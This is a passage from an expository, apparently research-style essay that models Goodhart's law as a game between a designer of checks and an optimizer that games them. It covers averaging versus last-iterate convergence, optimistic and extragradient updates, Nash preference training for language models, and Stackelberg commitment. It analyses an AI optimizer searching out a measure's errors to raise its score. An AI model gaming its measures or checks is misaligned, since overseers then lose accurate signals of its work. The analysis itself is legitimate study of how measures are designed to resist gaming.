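The designer also has to keep redrawing the check. Suppose one hidden check stays in force for ten of the optimizer's moves. The optimizer learns which check it is from the first payoff and games the other feature for the remaining nine moves. The designer then averages −0.9, which is almost as bad as announcing the check. With more possible checks, the optimizer would need longer to identify the one in force, but every score would help it do so.

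Even with perfect secrecy, the designer gets only the value of the game. That value is 0 here, so half of the gaming goes uncaught.

### Averaging strategies, scores and parameters

The folk theorem is about averaging strategies, where each case is scored by a single measure drawn at random. Averaging the scores of several measures, or the parameters of several neural networks, are different operations.

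Averaging scores means applying several measures to every case and taking the mean. If the optimizer's payoff is the score itself, this has the same expected effect as drawing one measure at random, but a threshold changes that. Suppose two spam filters score messages from 0 to 1 and block anything above 0.5. A message that scores 0.9 on one filter and 0 on the other averages 0.45, so it always gets through, whereas a random draw would block it half the time. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.55 and the message is always blocked. Averaging the scores creates a new fixed filter, which may be better or worse than the random draw, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

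Combining the scores is sometimes clearly better. Boosting is a method that builds an accurate classifier out of weak ones, and Freund and Schapire analyse it as a game in which one player picks a classifier and the other tries to pick a training example it gets wrong. Suppose there is a γ above zero such that, however the examples are weighted, some classifier has a weighted error of at most ½ − γ. Then there is a mix of classifiers that gets each example wrong with probability at most ½ − γ. A single classifier drawn from the mix could still be wrong nearly half the time, but a majority vote weighted by the mix is right on every training example, because more than half of the weight is on classifiers that are right. The training examples are fixed, though, whereas a spammer could respond to the vote.

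Averaging parameters means taking the mean of each parameter across several networks. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. With both numbers at 1, or both at −1, it returns the input unchanged. The average of these two settings is (0, 0), which returns zero for every input. The proof does not apply to averaged parameters because their payoff can differ greatly from the average of the payoffs. Parameter averaging may still help in practice, for example in GANs, but this theorem cannot explain why. Averaging strategies would mean keeping all the old networks. Hait and colleagues mention that averaging can be cumbersome for neural networks, which is one reason to want the last iterate to converge.

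### The measure in force today

A small gap for the average strategies puts almost no limit on the gap for the current ones. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, so a designer who plays "always check A" half the time and "always check B" the other half averages to a coin toss without ever using one. The current measure also has a weight of only 1/T in the average after T steps. After 10,000 steps, replacing today's coin toss with "always check A" would change the designer's average lean by 0.0001, but it would let an optimizer who knew of the change win every time.

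Hait and colleagues define random-iterate convergence, in which the average of the gaps tends to zero. This is stronger than convergence of the averaged strategies, though the two are easy to confuse. In the four-move loop of the checking game, the averaged strategies have a gap of 0, but the average of the gaps is 2. A designer who secretly draws an old measure for each case needs only the averaged strategies to be good, while one who draws an old measure once, publishes it and keeps it needs most of the old measures to be good individually.

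The designer can get the stronger property if the optimizer reacts fully and at once. Suppose the designer uses multiplicative weights and the optimizer best-responds to the designer's current odds in every step. The optimizer then has no positive regret, so the gap of the averages is at most the designer's average regret, as Orabona shows. The designer receives the worst payoff its current odds allow in every step. If those payoffs average close to the value of the game, the odds must have been close to optimal in most steps. With a starting lean of 0.1 and the step size used above, the designer's lean comes within 0.01 of zero after eight steps and stays there.

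### Why alternating best response is different

That result depends on the designer adjusting gradually. Jumping to the best response to the optimizer's last move is not a no-regret rule, so it offers no such protection. If the optimizer alternates between gaming A and gaming B, the designer always checks the one gamed on the previous step and earns −1 every time. Any fixed check would have earned 0 on average, so average regret stays at 1.

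When both players took turns best-responding in the original checking game, their averages matched the equilibrium only because the game is symmetric. If checking A takes less effort, so that the designer's payoff is uv + 0.5u, the optimizer games B 75 per cent of the time at equilibrium. Alternating best responses still produce the same four-move loop, so the optimizer's average is 50-50. Against that average, the designer could gain 0.5 by always checking A, and this gap doesn't shrink with more rounds. Fictitious play avoids this problem because its players best-respond to the whole history instead of the last move.

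Taking turns can also break the guarantee for players who have no regret at all. *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (2018) gives a counterexample, which we can restate as an audit. The designer earns 1 by auditing while the optimizer is gaming, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the players keep going through this loop:

| State | Designer | Optimizer | Whose regret counts here |
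|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not audit | Does not game | Designer's |
| 2 | Audits | Does not game | Optimizer's |
| 3 | Audits | Games | Designer's |
| 4 | Does not audit | Games | Optimizer's |

The designer's regret is computed over states in which every case of gaming is audited, and the optimizer's over states in which none is. Both therefore have zero regret, but each is active only half the time, and the gap of their averages stays at 0.5. The proof fails because the two regrets are computed from different pairs of strategies, so the payoffs no longer cancel.

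Burch and colleagues corrected the theorem by adding a term for how much the first mover's updates change that player's payoff against the opponent's current strategy. In the audit example, the updates lower the designer's payoff because the designer stops auditing while the optimizer is still gaming. If the first mover's updates never lower this payoff, the gap is again at most the sum of the average regrets. Burch and colleagues proved that CFR and CFR+ updates meet this condition, so their averages still converge when the players take turns.

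## Update rules whose last iterate converges, and their cost

A small change to the update rule can make the current strategies converge to an equilibrium, which is less clumsy than storing every old measure and drawing one at random. Plain GDA spirals outward on xy, and the remedies either use a prediction of the opponent's move or add an inward pull.

### Looking one step ahead

In the extragradient method, each player works out a tentative GDA step, measures the slope there, and then makes the real step from the original position. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, trace it to a 1976 paper by Korpelevich. On xy, with x as the optimizer's lean and y as the designer's, the rule is

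x̂ = x − hy and ŷ = y + hx,

x′ = x − hŷ and y′ = y + hx̂.

Substituting the first line into the second gives x′ = (1 − h²)x − hy and y′ = (1 − h²)y + hx, so

x′² + y′² = (1 − h² + h⁴)(x² + y²).

The factor is below 1 for every step size under 1. At h = 0.5 it is 0.8125, and 20 steps multiply the distance from equilibrium by about 0.125, while 20 steps of plain GDA multiply it by about 9.3. At h = 0.1, extragradient takes about 463 steps to reduce the distance tenfold, and plain GDA takes the same number to increase it tenfold.

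Each extragradient step needs two slope measurements. Optimistic GDA needs only one, because it reuses the previous slope:

x_{t+1} = x_t − 2h·y_t + h·y_{t−1},

y_{t+1} = y_t + 2h·x_t − h·x_{t−1}.

Since 2y_t − y_{t−1} is y_t plus the latest change in y, each player acts as if the opponent will repeat its last change. On xy, this converges for step sizes below 1/√3, about 0.58. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, proved that the last iterate converges in bilinear games, where the payoff is linear in each player's strategy. Their proof needed smaller steps for higher accuracy. *Interaction Matters* (2018) removed that requirement and showed that the distance to a solution shrinks exponentially at a fixed step size. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) went beyond bilinear games with a look-ahead rule that brings the players closer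 to a solution at every step.

Daskalakis and colleagues also simulated a very small GAN. The generator had to learn the mean of a two-dimensional normal distribution, (3, 4), and the discriminator was limited to linear functions. This game is xy with its centre moved. With plain gradient steps, the generator's estimate kept circling the true mean, although its time average was correct. The estimate converged to the true mean when they used optimistic steps. Gradient penalties, momentum and extra discriminator steps narrowed the loop but did not remove it.

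| Rule on xy, h = 0.5 | Slopes measured per step | Distance after 20 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1 | 9.3 |
| Alternating GDA | 1 | between 0.77 and 1.29 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.125 |
| GDA with a quadratic regularizer, m = 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Alternately negative steps | 1 | 0.056 |
| Optimistic GDA | 1 | 0.015 |

All of these figures assume that both players follow the rule. In a training run one programmer controls both players, but an email provider cannot ask spammers for their tentative next move. If only the designer uses optimistic steps and the optimizer uses plain gradient steps, the distance still grows at h = 0.1, but by about 0.3 per cent a turn, compared with 37 per cent when both use plain steps.

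### A pull towards a reference point

A regularizer penalizes a player for straying from some reference strategy. With a quadratic penalty of strength m on each player and the coin toss as the reference, the shared function becomes

xy + (m/2)x² − (m/2)y²,

and a GDA step gives x′ = (1 − hm)x − hy and y′ = (1 − hm)y + hx. The squared distance is multiplied by (1 − hm)² + h², which is below 1 exactly when

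h < 2m/(1 + m²).

At h = 0.5, any m between about 0.27 and 3.73 is enough for convergence. When m = h, the formulas are the same as those for extragradient, so two rows of the table agree.

Extragradient and regularized GDA converge to different points when the equilibrium is not at the reference point. In the version of the checking game where A is easier to check, with shared function xy + 0.5y, extragradient converges to the equilibrium at x = −0.5 and y = 0. With m = 0.5, regularized GDA converges to x = −0.4 and y = 0.2, so the optimizer games B 70 per cent of the time instead of 75, and the designer checks A 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. An optimizer who knows the designer's odds can exploit them to hold the designer's payoff to −0.1, whereas checking A half the time would guarantee the designer 0.

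Weakening the regularizer reduces this error and slows learning. In the same game, using the best step size for each m:

| Strength m | Designer's lean at the end (should be 0) | Steps to cut the distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 463 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | about 46,000 |

Moving the reference point avoids the trade-off. In the proximal point method, the players solve the regularized game, make the solution their new reference, and solve again. On xy, each round divides the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 + 1/m²), about 2.2 for m = 0.5. The process converges to the original equilibrium because the pull toward the reference disappears once the players stop moving. The drawback is that every change of reference requires solving a whole game, at least approximately.

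With regularization, a designer could also end the cycling in this model without the optimizer's cooperation, by returning part of the way to a fixed mix of checks at every revision. If only the designer adds the penalty and both players take small gradient steps, the squared distance on xy shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − hm + h² per step, for m below 2, so the pair converges when m is larger than h. In the version where checking A is cheaper, the designer still ends at a coin toss, because only a coin toss leaves the optimizer with no reason to move.

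### Unequal and negative steps

Giving one player larger steps than the other doesn't produce convergence on xy. If the optimizer's step size is a and the designer's is b, each update multiplies the area of a small region of starting points by 1 + ab instead of 1 + h². As long as neither step size is negative, the region can't shrink to a point, even if a and b vary over time.

Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, escape this argument by letting some steps be negative. In the first of each pair of steps the optimizer moves normally and the designer moves the wrong way, lowering its own payoff. In the second they swap roles:

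x′ = x − hy and y′ = y − hx,

x″ = x′ + hy′ and y″ = y′ + hx′.

The cross terms cancel, leaving x″ = (1 − h²)x and y″ = (1 − h²)y. At h = 0.5, each pair of steps removes a quarter of the distance to the equilibrium, and at h = 1 a single pair reaches it. Either step alone can increase the distance. For example, with h = 0.5, the first step moves x = 0.1 and y = −0.1 to 0.15 and −0.15, and the second moves them to 0.075 and −0.075.

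Shugart and Altschuler prove that GDA converges on xy only if the step sizes are sometimes negative, differ between the players and vary over time. Their simple schedule fails when slopes are not linear. For general convex-concave functions they use a randomized variant, and prove a rate only for the best strategies found during the run, not the last ones. The method also requires each player to move against its own interest at set times, so it suits a programmer who controls both players, but it doesn't describe how rivals behave.

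A milder change is to use different step sizes for the look-ahead and the actual update. In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) study a form of multiplicative weights with a small actual step and a look-ahead step so large that it is close to a best response. For games with a unique equilibrium, they prove that the duality gap shrinks geometrically, at a rate that depends on the game. They also prove that the method is not a no-regret rule. A designer who adopts it therefore gives up the no-regret guarantee, which holds against any opponent, for a convergence guarantee that requires the opponent to use the same rule.

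### Slower than the average

Golowich and colleagues proved that the last iterate of extragradient can be much further from equilibrium than the time average of its iterates. For smooth convex-concave functions, the gap after T iterations shrinks like 1/√T for the last iterate and 1/T for the average, and neither rate can be improved for this method.

The bound is weaker than the exponential convergence on xy because it has to cover games with arbitrarily low stakes. In the game σxy with small σ, the effective step is hσ, so an iterate that starts at distance 1 from the equilibrium is at distance about exp(−h²σ²T/2) after T steps, and its gap is roughly σ times that. The worst σ for a given T is 1/(h√T), which leaves a gap proportional to 1/√T. The average does better because the path still circles the equilibrium and opposite errors cancel. Its distance is at most about 2/(hσT), and multiplying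 by σ gives a gap of order 1/T for every σ. With h = 0.5 and T = 10,000, the worst σ is 0.02, and the gap is then more than 0.01 for the last iterate and less than 0.0005 for the average.

The lower bound applies only to rules that use the same fixed formula at every step. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gets around it by having each player run an ordinary algorithm privately and play the running average of its output. The difficulty is that the private algorithm needs to know how it would have done against the opponent's private strategy y_t, which nobody played. Because payoffs are linear, the player can work this out from the slopes it saw against the opponent's last two averages:

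slope against y_t = t × (slope against ȳ_t) − (t − 1) × (slope against ȳ_{t−1}).

The last iterate is then the average, and it converges just as fast. But both players have to use the method, and the formula multiplies any error in the observed slopes by about t, the number of rounds so far. After 1,000 rounds, an error of 0.001 in a payoff can become an error of 1 or more.

### The cost of a long memory

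Adding optimism to an update rule does not always make its last iterate converge fast. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) studied optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of rules in which each player keeps a running total of every payoff. For any small δ, they constructed a game with two moves per player in which the duality gap is still a constant after 1/δ rounds. By contrast, optimistic GDA has a gap of order 1/√T after T rounds, however small δ is.

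In their game, we can read the designer's losses as follows:

| | Optimizer plays 1 | Optimizer plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Check 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Check 2 | 0 | 1 |

With δ = 0.01, the designer should use check 1 about 99 per cent of the time and the optimizer should split its moves almost evenly. Early on, the players drift to check 1 and move 2. Check 1 then beats check 2 by ½ in every round, while the optimizer gains only δ by switching to move 1, so the optimizer shifts very slowly. By the time it returns to an even split, the designer has accumulated a large score in favour of check 1. The optimizer keeps moving towards move 1, against which check 2 would catch everything, but the designer goes on using check 1 until new losses cancel the old score. The players overshoot the equilibrium and begin another, slightly smaller loop. In a simulation of optimistic multiplicative weights, the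 probability of check 1 came so close to 1 that Cai and colleagues had to compute with 1,000 digits.

Optimistic GDA avoids this because it stores only its current strategy and the last slope. Once it uses check 1 all the time, further success by check 1 adds nothing to what it stores, so it can start shifting to check 2 as soon as check 2 becomes better. A designer can do the equivalent by judging a check on its recent record rather than on everything it has ever caught.

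An algorithm with a long memory cannot guarantee one speed of convergence for every game, but it can still converge fast in a particular game. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, analyse a relative of the poker algorithms that keeps all its past regrets. They prove that its last iterate converges to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game, and that it converges exponentially fast near a unique equilibrium if its step size settles at a low enough value. They ran it on 216 random games, and the step size met this condition in all 184 games where they could resolve the limit numerically, but random games may rarely resemble the one that Cai and colleagues built.

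### What the players can see

Like multiplicative weights, these rules use the payoff of every available move, but a designer may see only a noisy signal of whether the check they ran caught something. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Harder Path* how fast the last iterate can converge when each player sees only its own payoffs and the players do not communicate.

The lower bound comes from a two-by-two game. The optimizer's best mix is always 50-50, while the designer's depends on a small number ε that may be positive or negative. If the optimizer's probabilities are off by δ, the sign of ε changes the designer's average payoff by an amount proportional to δε. If the optimizer plays exactly 50-50, every check has the same average payoff, and the designer learns nothing about its own best mix. The designer can therefore learn only while the optimizer deviates from 50-50,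 but those deviations must shrink to zero for the last iterate to converge.

To detect the sign of ε through the noise, the designer needs the sum of (δ_t ε)² over all rounds to reach roughly 1, and the rate follows from this requirement.

- If the optimizer may stay far from 50-50, δ is constant, so Tε² must be about 1 and the designer can resolve ε down to T^(−1/2).
- If the current strategies must converge like t^(−a), δ_t is at most about t^(−a) and the sum is about T^(1−2a)ε². The designer's own error, which is about ε, must also be T^(−a). Then 1 − 4a = 0, so a = ¼.

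This calculation uses the mean-square gap. If only the expected gap has to be small, the best rate improves to T^(−1/3), because the optimizer can make rare but large mistakes, which reveal more for the same expected gap. Both rates are slower than the T^(−1/2) rate of the averages.

The obstacle disappears if players can see their opponent's moves. Hait and colleagues proved that the last iterate can then converge at a rate of t^(−1/2) with high probability, up to a factor that depends on the number of available moves. In their algorithm, the players keep their strategies fixed for periods that double in length. At the end of each period, they estimate the payoff for every pair of moves and solve the estimated game, with a penalty that keeps every move's probability above zero.

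| What each player sees | Gap of the current strategies | Rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Own noisy payoff only, mean-square gap | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Own noisy payoff only, expected gap | T^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| Own noisy payoff and opponent's move | T^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |

Even with the extra information, simply adding some random exploration to the best current estimate again gives a rate of only t^(−1/4). Hait and colleagues attribute this to the fact that playing a pair of moves doesn't reveal how exploitable that pair is. In one of their examples, the quality of the pair (3, 3) depends on an unknown payoff that appears only when one player uses move 2 and the other uses move 3. Those pairs are themselves very bad, so a learner that drops bad moves too early never observes that payoff.

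The comparison suggests that a designer can learn much more from recording how people game a measure than from recording how often they succeed. A designer who sees only pass rates is like the players in Fiegel and colleagues' setting. One who inspects the cases and notes which loophole each used is closer to the setting of Hait and colleagues, who give the similar example of a defender who sees which targets an attacker probed. Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds bring the gap to about 0.1 in Fiegel and colleagues' setting and 0.01 in Hait and colleagues' setting. Reaching 0.01 in the former would take 100 million rounds.

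The comparison is limited because, in the noiseless checking game, a payoff of +1 or −1 already shows what the optimizer did, so inspection adds nothing. The faster rate also requires both players to run the algorithm, see each other's moves and choose from a fixed list, but real optimizers invent new moves.

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) has since shown that learners can achieve the slow t^(−1/4) rate at every round, up to logarithmic factors, without fixing the number of rounds in advance. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, extends this result to games whose state changes with the players' moves. The best earlier rate for such learners in these games was about t^(−1/9).

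### Cyclic preferences in language-model training

Developers now apply these rules to language models, in a game where neither player sets the measure. Standard preference training assumes that every answer y has a score r(y), and that people prefer y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). These scores cannot represent cyclic preferences, but a group of people can have them. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A model that always moves to the answer that beats its current one will cycle forever, even though nobody has revised the measure.

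*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats this as a game between two policies, each a model's distribution over answers. Each policy produces an answer, and its payoff is the probability that raters prefer that answer to the other. The payoffs sum to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, and the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a probability of one third. The last iterate matters because averaging iterates is cumbersome for large neural networks.

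Most methods add a penalty of strength β on the policy's KL divergence from a reference model, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference's. This penalty serves the same purpose as the quadratic regularizer, and it also moves the equilibrium towards the reference. Developers often want that, because a model that moves too far from the reference tends to lose other abilities. Weak penalties again make learning inefficient. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this inefficiency can grow exponentially in 1/β with the standard iterative method, because the policy may not try enough different answers. The paper proposes a variant that avoids this by exploring deliberately.

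The last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights can also converge without a penalty. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that it converges exponentially after an initial phase if some equilibrium gives every answer positive probability. The rate depends on the game, as it must given the result on forgetting.

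Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, adapt extragradient to the penalized game. With θ as the vector of log-weights on answers, π as the policy it defines and P as the table of preference probabilities, the two half-steps are

θ̂ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβ(θ_ref + Pπ/β),

θ′ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβ(θ_ref + Pπ̂/β),

where π̂ is the policy for θ̂. They prove that the KL divergence from the penalized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per step. Noisy preference estimates don't change this rate, but they stop the policy at a distance that grows with the noise and with 1/β.

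The theorem requires a step size η of at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible answers. This limit is harmless with three answers, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 ten-token answers, so for text the guaranteed progress per step is practically zero. The proof also assumes that each answer's weight is a separate parameter, which isn't true in a neural network. The theorem is a reason to consider the rule sensible, but it can't be used to predict what happens in a real training run.

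Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, with another copy of the model as the judge. The best EGPO version beat the reference model in 77.4 per cent of comparisons, against 72.9 per cent for Nash-MD, the method from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. EGPO's two best versions won between 53 and 56 per cent of direct comparisons with Nash-MD. All the methods had trained on the same judge that decided these comparisons, so the results show which method best optimized for that judge's preferences, not which model people would prefer.

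Zhou and colleagues also report that the judge behaved non-transitively. A method called MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model, yet beat Nash-MD directly. These results don't form a cycle, since the reference model lost to both methods. Averaging over many prompts can produce this pattern even if every answer has a fixed score.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study more general parameterized policies in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They first prove that a policy trained against itself converges if the penalty is strong enough. They then add a second penalty that ties the policy to its own recent past, as in the proximal point method, and prove convergence without requiring the first penalty to be strong. Their practical version, Nash Prox, uses a slowly moving average of the model's parameters as the reference for the second penalty,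 which the proof does not cover exactly.

Tiapkin and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic games with cyclic preferences, where they could measure distance from equilibrium. Nash Prox did best. EGPO's look-ahead was not enough to stabilize a neural network in these games. Online DPO diverged; it assumes that every answer has a score and is not designed to find an equilibrium.

Their language-model test gave a different picture. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with one judge and compared the results with a larger, separate judge.

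| Nash Prox against | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| The model before preference training | 94.3% |
| Online IPO (the policy trained against itself) | 56.3% |
| Online DPO | 53.4% |

Tiapkin and colleagues left out EGPO and Nash-MD because each configuration would have taken about 1,000 GPU-hours. Online DPO, which had diverged on the synthetic games, won 52.8 per cent of comparisons against Online IPO and did nearly as well as Nash Prox. It should have done much worse if strong preference cycles had driven training, so probably either the cycles in this data were weak or training stopped before they mattered.

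*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a Nash-MD model won 59.8 per cent of text summarization comparisons against a model trained with a reward model. None of these language-model win rates measures the duality gap or shows whether a policy had stopped cycling. A model can win more comparisons because of better regularization, more exploration or a longer search for outputs the judge prefers.

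## Changing games, differing aims and neural networks

The theorems about cycles and averages assume that the payoffs never change and that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The guarantees for the current strategies also require a convex-concave payoff, so that neither player can get stuck at a strategy that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Metric arms races can violate all of these assumptions.

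A designer who switches between two known checks makes a move within a fixed game. The game itself changes when a designer invents a check, when an optimizer discovers a loophole, or even when a busy season puts more at stake.

### Stakes that rise and fall

Take the function xy again, with x as the optimizer's lean and y as the designer's, and multiply it by stakes a(t) that vary over time. Under continuous gradient steps,

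dx/dt = −a(t)y and dy/dt = a(t)x.

The players still circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, but they move faster when the stakes are high. Suppose the stakes alternate between 2 for π/2 units of time and 1 for π units. The players complete half a turn in each period, so they are on the same half of the circle whenever the stakes are high. If they start at x = 0.5 and y = 0, the designer favours A in the high-stakes periods and B in the low-stakes periods, which last twice as long. The time average of y therefore tends to −0.11. In the long run, only about 45 per cent of checks are on A, although the equilibrium is an even split between A and B throughout.

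*Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* proves by example that averages can fail in this way. In the example, the payoff changes sign, and the players go half a turn forwards, a quarter turn back and three quarters of a turn forwards, which returns them to their starting point. If they start at distance 1, their average leans are −2/(3π) and 2/(3π), about −0.21 and 0.21, instead of zero.

The averaging proof fails here because it replaces a sum of payoffs with the payoff of the average strategy, which works only if every term uses the same payoff function. When the stakes vary but stay positive, we can repair the proof by weighting each moment by its stakes. In the seasonal example, the low season lasts twice as long but counts half as much, so the leans cancel. A designer who picks old measures at random should therefore weight them by what was at stake while they were in force, not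 by how many days they lasted.

In this game, the failure also occurs only if the players happen to complete a whole number of turns in each period. Otherwise the errors from successive periods point in different directions and cancel in the long run.

Other results still hold when the payoffs change. The same paper proves that play returns close to its starting point infinitely often if the payoffs repeat and the equilibrium does not change. In two-player games, the average payoffs under follow-the-regularized-leader rules also converge to the average value of the games in the period, even if the average strategies are not at equilibrium.

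If the stakes fade instead of repeating, the players can stop away from equilibrium. In another of the paper's examples, the stakes shrink like 1/t². Players who start at time 2 turn through only half a radian in total, about 29 degrees, and come to rest as far from equilibrium as they began. A contest may therefore go quiet because it has stopped mattering to the players.

### Predictions from an old game

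Optimistic GDA and extragradient both converge on the fixed game xy, but they can behave differently when the game changes over time. In *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games*, Feng, Fu and colleagues (2023) proved that extragradient converges exponentially fast in every periodic game of the kind they studied, where strategies can be any real numbers and the games within a period share an equilibrium. They also built a game with period two in which optimistic GDA diverges exponentially for every step size.

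Apart from a change of scale, their example is xy with its sign flipped at every step. We can work out the growth rates for h = 0.1:

| Rule | Change in distance per step, fixed game | Change per step, sign flips every step |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| Extragradient | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| Optimistic GDA | −0.5% | +1.5% |

Here, the previous slope that optimistic GDA reuses comes from a game with the opposite payoffs, so the correction pushes the wrong way and makes matters three times worse than no correction. Extragradient avoids this problem because it takes both measurements in the current game.

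Few real contests reverse their payoffs at every step, but optimistic GDA can diverge even without a reversal. Feng and colleagues also ran both rules on three games in rotation, all with positive payoffs, and again extragradient converged while optimistic GDA diverged. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) extends the contrast to games with constrained strategies, such as probabilities that must stay between 0 and 1.

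Feng and colleagues proved that both rules converge if the changes to the game add up to a finite total, which holds when the changes shrink at least as fast as 1/t^p for some fixed p > 1. Extragradient also converges under the weaker condition that the changes tend to zero.

These results apply when the equilibrium stays in one place or the game approaches a limit. A new loophole may move the equilibrium, and then the players have to follow it. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) proves that optimistic gradient descent can do this if the games do not change too much. If the total distance the equilibrium moves and the sum of the squared changes in the payoffs both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, then in almost every round the players' strategies are close to equilibrium for that round's game.

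Anagnostides and colleagues allow the calculation to use approximate equilibria, because exact ones can jump when payoffs barely change. Suppose the designer's payoff is su, where u is the lean towards checking A and s alternates between +0.001 and −0.001 each round. The exact equilibrium then switches between "always check A" and "always check B" every round, yet a coin toss is never more than 0.001 worse than the best choice.

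In a metric arms race, whether the condition is met depends on how often someone discovers something new. If loopholes keep appearing at a steady rate and each moves the equilibrium by a similar amount, the total movement grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the guarantee no longer holds. If discoveries become rarer, the guarantee can hold. A designer can also cause the changes. *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities* (2024) notes that anyone who keeps modifying a game's parameters creates a time-varying game for its players.

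### An optimizer with no hostile aims

John_Maxwell objects to treating Goodhart's law as a contest. In an adversarial attack, someone selects an input because the model gets it wrong, whereas under Goodhart's law an AI selects an input because it scores well. The model may also get that input wrong, but he thinks the two cases are alike only in that models have weak spots. He suggests studying the problem without an opponent, by giving programs noisy samples of a function and asking them to guess where it is highest. The adversarial case is then an odd special case in which the program must choose between two points that someone picked after inspecting its model.

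However, an optimizer can do the same damage even if its objective is not to make anyone fail. When the score is M = G + X, the optimizer can raise M by increasing either the true goal G or the error X. If increasing X is easier, it will search for the measure's errors as an attacker would.

The difference between an optimizer and a true adversary matters once honest work is rewarded. Suppose the checking game has a third move, honest work, which gives the optimizer a payoff of c whatever the designer checks. Against a designer with lean u, gaming the less-checked feature earns |u| on average, so honest work is better for the optimizer whenever |u| is below c. With c = 0.2, the optimizer works honestly if the designer puts between 40 and 60 per cent of checks on A. A true adversary gains only what the designer loses, so it would never choose honest work for that reward.

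Honest work also removes the designer's reason to revise, so play can stop there. But if the designer announces one check at a time, |u| = 1 and gaming has a payoff of 1. The four-move cycle then continues unless the payoff from honest work is at least as high as the payoff from undetected gaming. So the objection that the zero-sum model can exaggerate the conflict is correct, but this helps only a designer whose checks are hard to predict.

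### A stable outcome that fails the true goal

When the players' aims differ in this way, an equilibrium need not be good for either player or for the true goal. Suppose the designer can use a simple test or a careful review, which subtracts 1 more from the designer's payoff, and the optimizer can work honestly or game the test.

| Designer | Optimizer | Designer's payoff | Optimizer's payoff | True goal |
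|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test | Works honestly | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Cheap test | Games | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Careful review | Works honestly | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Careful review | Games | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The cheap test is better for the designer whatever the optimizer does, and the optimizer's best response to it is gaming. So the only equilibrium is the second row, where the true goal scores 1 out of 10. Gradient learners converge to it without cycling, and better update rules would only get them there faster.

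The designer can do better by committing to a policy before the optimizer moves. Suppose the designer announces that it will carefully review a random share p of cases. The optimizer gets 2 from honest work and 3(1 − p) from gaming, so it works honestly once p is slightly above one third. The designer then gets 4 − p, or about 3.67, instead of 2, and the score on the true goal is 10.

Game theorists call a player who does this a Stackelberg leader, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A simultaneous learner never finds the policy, because it asks only how its payoff would change if the optimizer carried on as before. In this game the answer is always that fewer reviews would save money. A leader looks at the whole effect of a change in p:

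direct effect + (effect of the optimizer's behaviour on the designer) × (change in that behaviour as p changes).

Simultaneous gradient play leaves out the second term, though some methods for training classifiers against attackers include it. (The formula needs the optimizer to respond smoothly. In the table the response is a jump at p = ⅓, so the leader has to compare payoffs on either side.)

The commitment must also be credible, because once the optimizer works honestly, the designer would gain by quietly dropping the reviews, and gaming would return. In a zero-sum matrix game, by contrast, the designer does no better by committing to odds in advance than in simultaneous equilibrium play.

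Payments can also steer the players. Anagnostides and colleagues describe work in which a mediator guides no-regret learners to a desirable equilibrium by adding payments to the game that shrink to zero over time. Like commitment, this requires someone who looks past the players' current moves and knows which outcome to aim for.

### Shapley's cycle

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that the frequencies of moves under fictitious play need not converge when the game is not zero-sum. His example uses three features, A, B and C. The designer earns 1 for checking the feature that the optimizer games. The optimizer earns 1 for gaming the feature that follows the checked one in the cycle A, B, C, A. All other payoffs are zero, so if the designer checks A while the optimizer games C, both get nothing.

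The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each feature a third of the time. Under fictitious play, they instead go through six pairs of moves:

| Designer checks | Optimizer games | Who earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Optimizer |
| B | B | Designer |
| B | C | Optimizer |
| C | C | Designer |
| C | A | Optimizer |
| A | A | Designer |

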